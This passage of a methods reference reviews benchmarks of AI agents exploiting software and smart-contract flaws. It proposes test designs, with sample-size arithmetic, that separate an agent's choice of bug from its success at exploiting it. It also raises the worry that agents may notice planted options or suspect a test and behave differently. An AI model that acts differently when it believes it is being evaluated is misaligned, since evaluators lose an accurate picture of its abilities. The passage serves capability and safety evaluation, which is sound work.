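An agent with one target still has to decide whether to keep going. Opus 4.7 had fewer successes than the older Opus 4.6, and its runs averaged 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw impossible to exploit. When that judgment is wrong, the agent has made a triage error within an assigned task.

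Some of those judgments may have been right. Wang and colleagues can't prove that every flaw in the benchmark is exploitable, and all the models together exploited only 239 of the 898, even with some runs of up to six hours. Stopping early on one of those 239 was a mistake in hindsight, but nobody knows whether it was a mistake on the other 659.

Stopping early also gains an agent nothing in this test, because it can't use the leftover time on another task. By the logic of the marginal value theorem, an agent with no better option should keep working on even an unpromising flaw until its time runs out. Opus 4.7's readiness to quit might be an advantage if agents could choose among several flaws under a shared budget. But more time doesn't always help, as Opus 4.6 made virtually no progress after the first 30 minutes, even with a six-hour limit.

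A low score on an assigned target can also understate ability when a model refuses tasks. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 declined 23.

Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) gives a better idea of how much early stopping lowers scores. The agent receives a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it, and programs check how many of 16 steps towards a full exploit it completes. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on 41 of these flaws in two ways, both with a limit of 300 turns. The model completed an average of 11.80 steps when it made a single uninterrupted attempt. When the harness told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a full exploit, the average rose by about 7%, to 12.61.

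Grading by steps also shows where weaker models get stuck. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws it was given, but only Opus 4.6 and later Claude models made any progress in turning them into exploits. Mythos Preview reached a full exploit on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model in its runs reached one, so a pass-or-fail test would have scored all the others zero.

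### What the hints in EVMbench remove

EVMbench tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released it in February 2026 with about 120 flaws from 40 security audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three separately scored modes. In detect mode, the agent audits the code and earns credit for each known flaw it reports. In patch mode, it must repair the flaws without breaking the program. In exploit mode, it must drain money from contracts running on a test blockchain.

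The best exploit score was about 72%, from GPT-5.3-Codex, while the best detection score was 45.6%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The exploit score was higher even though an agent has to find a flaw before it can exploit it. One reason is that the exploit tasks cover only 24 of the flaws. Another, according to OpenAI, is that the goal in exploit mode is explicit, so agents keep going until the money is gone, whereas in detect mode they sometimes stop after finding one flaw. The detection score therefore depends partly on when an agent stops looking.

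Agents scored much higher on EVMBench, a smart contract benchmark, when they were given hints. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that exploit rates rose from 63% to 96% and patch rates from 39% to 94% when agents were told where a flaw was. The article doesn't name the model, the tasks or the level of detail in the hints. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) cites slightly different figures from the benchmark's own paper: a rise from 65.2% to 95.7% for exploits, and a patch score of 90.2% for GPT-5.2 when it was told which mechanism was broken. It also notes that two versions of the benchmark's paper differ slightly, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

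If the score with hints is s, dividing the score without hints by s gives f × r, the chance that an unaided agent reaches the right flaw and commits to it. The Decoder's figures give 0.63/0.96, or 66%, for exploits and 0.39/0.94, or 41%, for patches. This assumes that an agent that finds the flaw unaided is as likely to finish as one given a hint, even though it has used some of its budget on the search.

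EVMbench concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". But a hint about a flaw's location spares the agent both finding the flaw and choosing it over other suspicious code. An agent that had noticed the flaw and passed it over would benefit from the hint just as much as one that had never seen it. The rise in scores with hints therefore shows that agents lose most of their points before repair or transaction construction, but not whether they lose them by failing to find the flaw or by ranking it too low.

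*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 920 flaws in open-source software. Agents were good at writing repairs but had more trouble detecting flaws and producing inputs that triggered them, which lowered their scores on the whole task. The benchmark also has a patch-only setting, in which the agent starts with a triggering input and the crash record.

### Whether finding or finishing is the bottleneck

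In March 2026, Peng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the EVMbench team. They collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts that happened after every model they tested was released, so no model could have seen them in training. The best agent, built on Opus 4.6, detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be graded (65%). Five agents then tried to exploit all 22 without hints, with six hours for each attempt, and none of the 110 attempts succeeded.

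Failure to find the flaws can't explain this result. In detection runs, the same five models identified the right flaw in 52 of 103 graded cases. If agents could complete the task for nearly every flaw they found, as they did with hints in EVMbench, about half of the 110 attempts should have succeeded.

Agents could still be having trouble ranking suspected flaws as well as finishing exploits. Detection scores don't penalize false alarms, so an agent that lists twenty suspected flaws gets full credit if the real one is among them. In exploit mode, the same agent has to decide which of the twenty to develop. Peng and colleagues observed that agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan of attack. That fits a ranking problem, but they also saw agents give up after repeated failures and fail to link the necessary steps, which fits a problem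 with finishing. Rerunning the 22 cases with the flaw supplied would help separate the two.

Both findings can be true because what limits agents depends on the task. On EVMbench's curated exploit tasks, agents nearly always succeeded once they knew where to look, so most failures came from not finding the right flaw. The real attacks required the agent to work with the live state of other contracts, obtain the tokens it needed and end with a profit, so finding the flaw may be the easier part of tasks like these.

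The 110 failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only 22 attacks. An agent that failed all 22 could still have a true success rate of up to about 13%. Anthropic's advice that a zero pass rate is often a sign of a broken task applies here too, although Peng and colleagues chose only attacks they could reproduce in isolation.

Stronger models have since done better on comparable tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart-contract attacks reported since January 2026. Each model had eight attempts per contract to find the flaw and exploit it in simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12.

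EVMbench's answer key also has problems. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that sells audits of smart contracts, reviewed part of the dataset and concluded that at least four flaws labelled as high severity can't be exploited. If so, an agent in detect mode scores higher for reporting these false alarms than for correctly dismissing them. Four flaws are about 3% of the dataset, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring agents in Peng and colleagues' detection ranking.

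OpenZeppelin also points out that models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. A model that remembers a report can name the flaw without finding or ranking it. This may have inflated the EVMbench scores, but memory can't be the main reason Opus 4.6 detects flaws well. In Peng and colleagues' runs, the model detected 47.5% of the flaws in the old audits and 65% of those in the new attacks, although the newer flaws may have been easier to spot.

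### Models that find equally well and finish differently

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores finding a flaw and exploiting it separately, on 100 tasks from real software. The agent receives two compiled versions of a program, one with a flaw and one with it repaired, but no source code or description. It earns one score for an input that crashes only the flawed version, and another for capturing a flag from a running copy of that version.

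| Agent | Recovered the flaw | Captured the flag by an exploit | Got no further than a crash on the 22 tasks that some agent exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | 2 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | 13 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | 17 |

GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 recovered flaws at almost the same rate, but GPT-5.6 exploited more than three times as many programs. Many of the 100 tasks may be impossible to exploit, so the drop from 88% to 20% overstates how often GPT-5.6 failed at something it could have done. The last column therefore counts only tasks that at least one agent exploited. This favors GPT-5.6, because its own exploits account for 20 of those 22 tasks.

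The exploitation score also partly measures ranking, because an agent can earn it by using a flaw other than the repaired one. In four of its successful runs, GPT-5.6 judged the repaired flaw too weak to build on and found a better one. In some unsuccessful runs, by contrast, agents persisted with ideas that could not have worked. In one, Kimi K3 pursued a part of the program that ordinary input never reaches.

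Hints helped much less here than in EVMbench. On 50 of the tasks, a description of the flaw raised Kimi K3's recovery rate from 64% to 70% and led to one exploit. GPT-5.6's recovery rate fell from 90% to 86% and its exploitation rate from 24% to 20%, a difference of two tasks in each case. GPT-5.6 already found nearly all the flaws without help, so a description could add little. How much a hint helps therefore depends on which stage the agent struggles with.

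Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz evaluation gives similar results. The agent starts from one of roughly 830 entry points into open-source programs, with no clues about flaws, and its grade depends on how much control it gains over the program. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. They earned the top grade 17, 13 and 4 times, respectively. Luck could easily explain the difference between 17 and 13, but probably not the one between 17 and 4.

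Nearly equal rates of finding don't prove equal skill, since all three models may have found everything there is to find. The gap in top grades doesn't purely reflect ability to finish either, because an entry point can lead to several flaws, and an agent that develops the wrong one gets a lower grade even if it could have finished another. Training may also explain part of the gap, since SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic chose not to train Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

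### Why most tests skip ranking

Ranking is harder to grade than finding or finishing. A script can check whether an input causes a crash or whether a flag is correct, but not whether an agent was right to decide that a flaw wasn't worth pursuing. Many benchmarks also build each task around a single flaw from past records, so the agent has nothing to rank unless the target program happens to contain others.

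Two benchmarks test part of the ranking stage on its own. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a software project and a known flaw in a component the project uses. The agent has to decide whether the flaw affects the project. It does in only 22 of the 75 cases. Human annotators took about half an hour per case to determine the right answers.

The two best models had almost the same overall score but made different mistakes. On average, Opus 4.6 raised about six false alarms per run and missed about three real problems, while GPT-5.5 raised about two false alarms and missed six. When choosing from a menu of bugs, an agent with Opus 4.6's tendency would waste more effort on dead ends, while one with GPT-5.5's would pass up more real bugs.

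Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, had eight older models rate the severity of 240 flaws from their discoverers' reports. The best model and prompt got 49.6% right, only about ten points better than answering "medium" every time. Most errors were overestimates, and every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the flaws too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Newer models may do better, but an agent with this bias would find many weak bugs tempting.

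Both benchmarks present flaws one at a time, so the agent never has to compare them or divide a budget among them. They also use the same answer key for every model, so they can't show which flaw would be best for a particular agent to work on.

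## Test designs that separate triage from follow-through

To find out whether an agent chose well, a tester has to measure its choices and its success rates separately, on the same set of options. This section proposes five designs for doing so. Researchers have run parts of several of them. Which design to use depends on what the score is for.

### Which quantity to measure

A company that plans to give an agent a backlog of bugs and let it work unsupervised needs the free-choice score, measured on a set of tasks that resembles that backlog. The agent will choose which bugs to work on, so a forecast of its performance should reflect both its good and bad choices.

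Someone judging how dangerous a model is needs its success rates on assigned targets, because a skilled attacker can point the model at the targets where it does best. Such an attacker's success rate is therefore closer to the model's rate on its best target than to its free-choice score. A novice who can't tell a good target from a bad one has to rely on the model's choices, so the free-choice score is a better guide to what they could do.

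A developer who wants to know what to improve in the model needs both.

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that a theory of validity has to cover both what a score means and how people use it. A free-choice test meant to measure skill at exploitation risks what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, or score differences with extraneous causes. An assigned test meant to measure security work as a whole risks construct underrepresentation, which means it is too narrow to cover the ability.

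Real targets rarely come labelled, so there is a case for counting triage as part of the skill being tested. But a person or a harness can often do it for the agent, which is a reason to control for it instead. If one sentence in the prompt would stop the agent from wasting its budget, a low score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

Whether to count triage as part of the skill depends mainly on who will choose the targets when the model is in use. A tester who does count it should use several sets of targets, because a model that happens to be drawn to one particular bug in one set may triage well in others.

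### Free-choice and assigned arms

Doctors face a similar problem when patients prefer one treatment to another. In 1989, Rücker proposed a trial with two random draws, which *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. The first draw splits patients into two arms. Patients in one arm choose their treatment, and the second draw assigns treatments to patients in the other.

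For agents, the tester randomly assigns each run to a free-choice arm, where the agent gets all the options, or an assigned arm, where it gets one picked at random. In the assigned arm, the tester should remove the other options, for example by patching the other bugs. Just naming the assigned option isn't enough, because agents in ExploitGym often captured the flag through a different bug. If the other options can't be removed, a judge can check which bug the exploit used, as in ExploitGym.

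Together, the free-choice and assigned arms can show how the agent would have done on an option it passed over. In an invented example with two bugs, A and B, the agent picks A in 80% of free-choice runs. It succeeds in 6% of those runs and in 30% of the runs where it picks B. In the assigned arm, it succeeds in 5% of runs on A and 14% of runs on B.

Because the tester split the runs at random, the agent would have picked A in about 80% of the assigned runs. If x is its success rate on B in those runs, then 0.14 = 0.8x + 0.2 × 0.30, so x is 10%. The same reasoning gives a 1% success rate on A in the runs where it would have picked B.

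| Runs | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pick A (80%) | 6% | 10% (calculated) |
| Agent would pick B (20%) | 1% (calculated) | 30% |

The agent was right to pick B when it did, but it would also have done better on B in the runs where it chose something else. It scored 10.8% with free choice and would have scored 14% by always working on B. Random picking would have scored 9.5%, so the selection gain is positive, at 1.3 points, even though the agent lost 3.2 points by misallocating its effort.

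Walter and colleagues also define a preference effect, which is half the difference between the two rows' values of A minus B, here [(6 − 10) − (1 − 30)]/2 = 12.5 points. An effect of zero would mean that the agent's choice in a run carried no information about which bug suited that run.

These calculations assume that the agent does equally well on a bug whether it chose the bug or the tester assigned it. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, call this the assumption of no design effect. The assumption fails if surveying the menu uses budget that an assigned run can spend on the exploit. A third arm, in which the agent sees the whole menu but must work on an assigned bug, would help show how much this matters. Wang and colleagues ran a version of this check in R³-Bench and found a small average difference.

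With more than two options, the arms give only a range for how often the agent would have succeeded on option B in the runs where it picked option A. Suppose the agent picks A in 80% of runs and B and C in 10% each, and it succeeds on B 20% of the time, both when it picks B and when the tester assigns it. In the runs where it picked A, its success rate on B could have been anywhere from 10% to 22.5%, depending on what that rate would have been in the runs where it picked C.

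Knox and colleagues narrow such ranges by asking people what they prefer before randomising them. They allow for inaccurate answers, because people often misreport what they would choose. Long, Little and Lin (2008), in *Causal Inference in Hybrid Intervention Trials Involving Treatment Choice*, instead statistically model how people's choices relate to their recorded characteristics. Agents can also misreport their choices, as ALLOCBENCH suggests, but a tester can measure the missing success rates directly by copying runs when the agent chooses, which is impossible with patients.

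Walter and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which 69% of the patients who could choose had no preferred treatment. They show that ignoring such patients, or assuming that preference effects don't apply to them, can bias the estimates. Testers of agents should likewise count uncommitted runs as a separate group.

The design's main weakness is that it needs many more runs when an agent nearly always makes the same choice, so strong distractors are the hardest to study this way. If results vary equally in every group, the variance formula in Walter and colleagues' paper implies that the free-choice arm should get between 41% and 50% of the runs. It also implies that measuring the preference effect equally precisely takes about 3 times as many runs when the agent picks one of two options 80% of the time as when it splits its choices evenly, and about 38 times as many when it picks one option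 95% of the time.

### From raw counts to a selection gain

The next table shows invented counts for one model on a menu of four bugs. The free-choice arm had 200 runs, and the assigned arm had 50 runs on each bug.

| Bug | Free runs that committed to it | Successes | Assigned runs | Successes | p | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 | 50 | 3 | 60% | 6% |
| B | 40 | 8 | 50 | 12 | 20% | 24% |
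| C | 20 | 3 | 50 | 8 | 10% | 16% |
| D | 20 | 1 | 50 | 3 | 10% | 6% |
| Total | 200 | 18 | 200 | 26 | 100% | 13% (average) |

The free-choice score is 18/200, or 9%. Random picking would have scored 13%, the plain average of the assigned rates, so the selection gain is −4 percentage points.

Weighting each s by its p gives 10.6%, so the agent's choice of bugs accounts for 2.4 of the 4 points lost. The agent also did slightly worse on each bug in the free-choice arm than in the assigned arm, which accounts for the other 1.6 points. It may have spent some of its budget reading the menu, or the difference may be due to chance.

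The whole loss could be due to chance. The standard error of the selection gain is about 3.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +2 points. Detecting a true loss of 4 points with 80% probability would take about 930 runs in each arm.

The evidence on bug B is somewhat stronger. The agent succeeded in 24% of its assigned runs on B, 15 points (about 2.4 standard errors) above its free-choice score. But B's rate is the highest of the four measured, so luck probably inflated it. Before claiming that the agent should have worked on B, a tester should run B again and use only the new results.

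### How many runs a comparison needs

To detect a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 4% from 12%, roughly the rise Sonnet 4.6 showed on the Firefox test, takes about 176 runs per arm at 80% power. That power means the test would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five.

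If several runs share an item, such as a starting bug, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per item and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same item. With five runs per item and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement triples to about 530 runs per arm.

| Success rates to tell apart | Independent runs per arm | Five runs per item, correlation 0.5 |
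|---|---|---|
| 4% and 12% | 176 | 529 |
| 4% and 8% | 549 | 1,646 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,858 | 5,574 |
| 50% and 58% | 605 | 1,814 |

At that correlation, 250 runs would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones, and a test of that size would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 12%. If both arms use the same items, comparing them item by item removes some of the shared variation, so fewer runs may be enough.

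Single runs can be misleading. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 24 invented tasks in travel, office work, coding and similar areas. Each model did each task once with the right information from the start and once with a correction partway through. In 52 of the 360 pairs of runs, the model succeeded with the right information from the start but failed with the late correction. In 20 pairs, the reverse happened. With only one run per condition, we can't tell which of these differences the correction caused.

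### Removing or adding one option at a time

To find which option is responsible for a low score, a tester can run the full menu, then rerun it with each option removed in turn. The change in score when an option is missing estimates that option's effect. Ten options require eleven menus, or 1,936 runs at 176 runs per menu. A tester can try out a new bug the same way before including it, by adding it to a fixed menu and measuring the change in score.

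With fifty bugs on the menu, leaving out several at random in each run is more efficient than leaving out one at a time. Suppose each run omits each bug with 10% probability, so a typical menu still has 45. If the agent scores about 10%, 5,100 runs would measure the effect of each bug with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing the same number of runs equally among 51 menus (the full menu and 50 that each lack one bug) would give a standard error of about 4.2 points.

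Either version directly measures the effect of removing an option, without assumptions about where the freed effort goes. But two near-duplicate bugs can hide each other's effects, and random omission would remove both in only about 1% of runs, so the tester should remove obvious duplicates together. A change in score also doesn't show whether the agent spent too long on the removed option or should never have started it.

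Anthropic's Firefox comparison is a partial example because it removed two bugs at the same time. Rajput and colleagues added options one at a time, but they tested a model that labels text in a single step.

### Changing how promising an option looks

An agent may choose a bug because it can tell that the bug is tractable or because the report makes it look that way. To separate these two causes, a tester can create four versions of one bug and put each in turn into the same menu. Two versions look promising and two look dull, for example because their reports give different severity ratings. Within each pair, one is easy to finish and the other is hard, perhaps because a memory protection complicates a late step of the exploit. The table shows invented figures for how often an agent chooses each version.

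| | Easy to finish | Hard to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Looks promising | 80% | 70% |
| Looks dull | 30% | 20% |

A promising report raises the choice share by 50 percentage points, while being easy raises it by only 10, so this agent responds mostly to the report. If it drops the hard version soon after starting, the promising report does little harm. If it keeps working on the hard version, the tester has found that the agent is too easily drawn to promising reports and also takes too long to give up.

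Testing the four versions takes about 700 free-choice runs. Another 700 assigned runs would be needed to check that the rewording left the success rate unchanged and that the memory protection lowered it. Some agent must still be able to complete the hard version.

The weakness is that appearances are often informative. If most bugs with a high severity rating are exploitable, an agent that trusts the rating is behaving sensibly, but a menu in which half the ratings are wrong will penalise it. The tester can reduce this problem by making misleading reports about as common in the test as they are in practice. *Advertising to Agents* changed only the appearance of options.

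### Letting one model choose and another execute

In this design, one model surveys the options under a small fixed budget and picks one. A second model then works only on that option. The tester runs every pairing of models, including each model with itself.

Suppose there are two bugs, A and B. The weak executor succeeds on 2% of attempts at A and 20% at B, while the strong one succeeds on 90% at A and 30% at B. A bold chooser picks A 80% of the time, and a cautious one picks it 20% of the time. The expected scores are as follows:

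| Chooser | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5.6% | 78% |
| Cautious | 16.4% | 42% |

The cautious chooser nearly triples the weak executor's score but nearly halves the strong one's, so neither chooser is better in general. Comparing the columns shows the effect of execution, and comparing the rows shows which chooser suits which executor. Telling the chooser which executor will do the work would test whether it can adjust its choice to that executor's ability.

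Five models make 25 pairings, which take 4,400 runs at 176 runs each. A tester who knows every model's p and s can calculate the expected scores, as in the table, and run a few pairings to check them.

The main weakness of this design is the handover from the chooser to the executor. If the chooser passes on only the name of its choice, the executor loses whatever the chooser learned while looking, but if it also passes on its notes, it has already started the executor's job. The design also tests only the first choice, because the executor can't go back and pick another option. A variant could pause every run at set times and let the chooser decide whether the executor should continue or switch.

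### Asking for predicted success

In the last design, the agent reads the menu and estimates its chance of success on each option if it worked on that option alone. The tester then compares these estimates with the same model's results when it was assigned each option.

One standard measure is the Brier score, the average of (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If an agent predicts a 70% chance of success on a bug where it succeeds 2% of the time, its Brier score on that bug will average 0.48, compared with 0.02 if it had predicted 2%.

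The agent's ranking needs a separate score. Suppose an agent's true success rates on three bugs are 2%, 20% and 10%, and it predicts 11% for all of them. Its Brier score will be good, but its predictions don't help it choose a bug. A simple way to score the ranking is to subtract the success rate on the option the agent ranked first from the rate on the best option. For an agent that ranked the first bug highest, the difference would be 18 percentage points.

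The predictions take very little compute, but checking them would take 1,760 assigned runs for ten options. A tester who has already run the assigned arm needs only the predictions. Cheng, Cai and colleagues ran a simpler version when they asked models whether tasks were feasible.

The weakness of this design is that an agent may predict well and still act badly, as the models in ALLOCBENCH did. That mismatch can also be useful for diagnosis, because if the agent ranks the bugs correctly but then works on the wrong one, better estimates won't help it.

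A tester can go further and give the agent its own measured success rates before it starts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*, ran a similar test on agents that order food, shop and book travel for simulated users. These agents normally have to infer each user's tastes from past conversations and purchases. When the researchers gave them the true preferences, performance improved, but the two best model families still scored only 52.7% and 51.2%. Missing information about the users therefore explained only part of the agents' failures. Similarly, if an agent given its own success rates still picked bug A, the tester could rule out a wrong estimate of those rates as the cause.

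### The five designs compared

The run counts below assume ten options, one model and 176 independent runs per condition, unless the table says otherwise.

| Design | What it estimates | Approximate runs | Main weakness | What researchers have run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-choice and assigned arms | p, s and selection gain | 1,936 | Imprecise when the agent nearly always picks the same option | Trials with patients; R³-Bench's solo and shared-budget runs |
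| Removing one option at a time | Effect of each option on the score | 1,936 | Near-duplicates hide each other | Removal of two bugs together in the Firefox test |
| Changing appearance and difficulty | What attracts the agent | 1,408 for one altered option | Penalises sensible trust in reports | Changes of wording alone |
| One model chooses, another executes | Effect of each model's choices on every model's score | 4,400 for five models | Loses information at the handover | A proposal here |
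| Predicted success | The agent's knowledge of its own ability | 1,760, or almost none after an assigned arm | Agents may not act on their predictions | Judgments of whether tasks were feasible |

The two arms are usually the best place to start, because they measure both main quantities and their assigned runs can be reused to score predictions. The other designs are more useful once a tester has found a loss and wants to explain it.

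In every design, each run should present the options in a new random order. The tester should alternate between conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that a change in the harness or the model's servers affects all conditions equally.

### Building the menu

Three benchmarks from 2026 have rules for adding distractors, although none uses the word exactly as this reference does. In AGIBenchmark, a distractor is a tempting wrong answer, such as a cheap first-class fare that company policy forbids. The nearest equivalent in VitaBench 2.0 is clutter, which means irrelevant or misleading records of past behaviour. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) uses the word for both kinds, including outdated records and conflicting versions of a document, and for obstacles such as search results that run over several pages. None of these would be the best choice for a more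 capable agent, so the rules need some changes to suit a menu of bugs.

AGIBenchmark counts something as a distractor only if a solution that follows it fails under the scoring rule; departing from the intended route isn't enough. When a test lets the model choose from a menu of bugs, the equivalent evidence is how often the model succeeds on each bug when assigned it. A test's authors can guess in advance which bugs will be distractors, but they have to run the model to find out.

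AutoGym requires each task to have at least one valid route to success after all the distractors are added, and human inspectors checked this for every task it kept. A test of triage needs a stricter rule because every option is supposed to be legitimate. Each option should have its own reference solution, unless the tester is deliberately studying impossible tasks.

Checks like these can change the results considerably. AutoGym generated 350 candidate tasks in one configuration, and 57% were hard, meaning that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.30 on each. After the researchers repaired some tasks and discarded others, 39% of the remaining 280 were hard, so much of the apparent difficulty had come from faulty tasks.

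AGIBenchmark also includes 147 scripted wrong solutions, each of which must fail in the intended way. One kind takes the first offer listed. Similar scripts can choose from a menu of bugs by always taking the first, taking the one with the highest severity rating, or picking at random. The tester can calculate their scores without more runs, using the model's success rates when it is assigned each bug. If taking the first bug in a shuffled list scores as well as the model's own choices, the model's triage isn't helping it.

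AutoGym can analyze a model's failures and generate similar tasks. In one case, its developers used the failures of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to build 92 tasks about dates and schedules. Of these tasks, 20.7% were hard for that model, compared with 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is useful for training, but a menu built around the distractors that attract one model would make a comparison between models unfair. The tester should finalize the menu before seeing any results, or draw on the failures of all the models being compared.

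Finally, the tester needs a way to record what the agent is working on. R³-Bench gives agents two commands that don't count against their budget, one to announce the problem they are about to work on and one to put it aside. These commands make it much easier to measure the effort spent on each problem than using a transcript alone. They could also change the agent's behaviour by reminding it that it can switch problems, so the tester should run some trials without them.

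### Objections

The first objection is that testing one model on ten bugs requires nearly 2,000 runs, each of which can take hours. A tester who needs only the selection gain can use fewer runs by pooling the assigned results. Testers can also run the free-choice arm first, then assign only the bugs that the agent chose in a large share of those runs, plus a few that it neglected. But this can miss the bug on which the agent would have done best.

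Running only part of a benchmark is a less dependable way to save money. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to see how many tasks were needed to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark about whether one agent scored higher than another. Huang allowed error rates of up to 5% and up to a quarter of comparisons to stay undecided. For AppWorld, a test of agents that operate everyday apps, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, required 90%, and for the related SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough.

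Huang's method could also work for assigned runs, where each result doesn't depend on the others, but not for free-choice runs, because leaving out one bug can change what the agent does with the rest.

The second objection is that agents may behave differently on an invented menu than on a real one. Testers can avoid this problem by using real findings, as Anthropic did in the Firefox test. For forecasting unaided work, the most realistic menu would be the one each model finds for itself. But models with different menus can't be compared directly, so testers also need a shared menu to compare triage.

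The third objection is that agents may notice planted options and avoid them, or behave differently because they suspect a test. AutoGym's tasks suggest that natural-looking distractors are hard to make. A separate AI judge gave one set 86 out of 100 for the realism of its environments and took off marks mainly because the distractors didn't fit in naturally. As a precaution, testers can show the menu to people or to another model and ask which option was planted. If one bug in ten is planted and they can't tell which, they should be right about 10% of the time. If they do much better, the agent might also be able to spot the planted bug.

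Anthropic's approach has the advantage of removing real options, so testers don't have to plant anything. Testers can also search the transcripts for signs that the agent suspected it was being tested, and report how often this happened in each arm. They shouldn't simply discard those runs, because the agents that noticed may be more capable, or may have been looking at a particular bug when they noticed.

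### What a report should publish

Most of this information already exists in the logs of a free-choice test. The assigned results are the main addition. A report should include:

- the full menu, how the testers chose it and whether they shuffled it
- what the prompt said about grading, partial credit and switching between options
- the model, the harness version, and the budget for each run
- for every option, the number of free-choice runs that committed to it, the tokens spent on it and the successes
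- the rule for deciding which option a run committed to, and the number of uncommitted runs
- for every option that the testers assigned, the number of runs and successes, and how they enforced the assignment
- the free-choice score, the average assigned success rate and the selection gain, with margins of error that allow for runs sharing an item
- the smallest difference between models that the testers would treat as meaningful, and which comparisons were too close to decide
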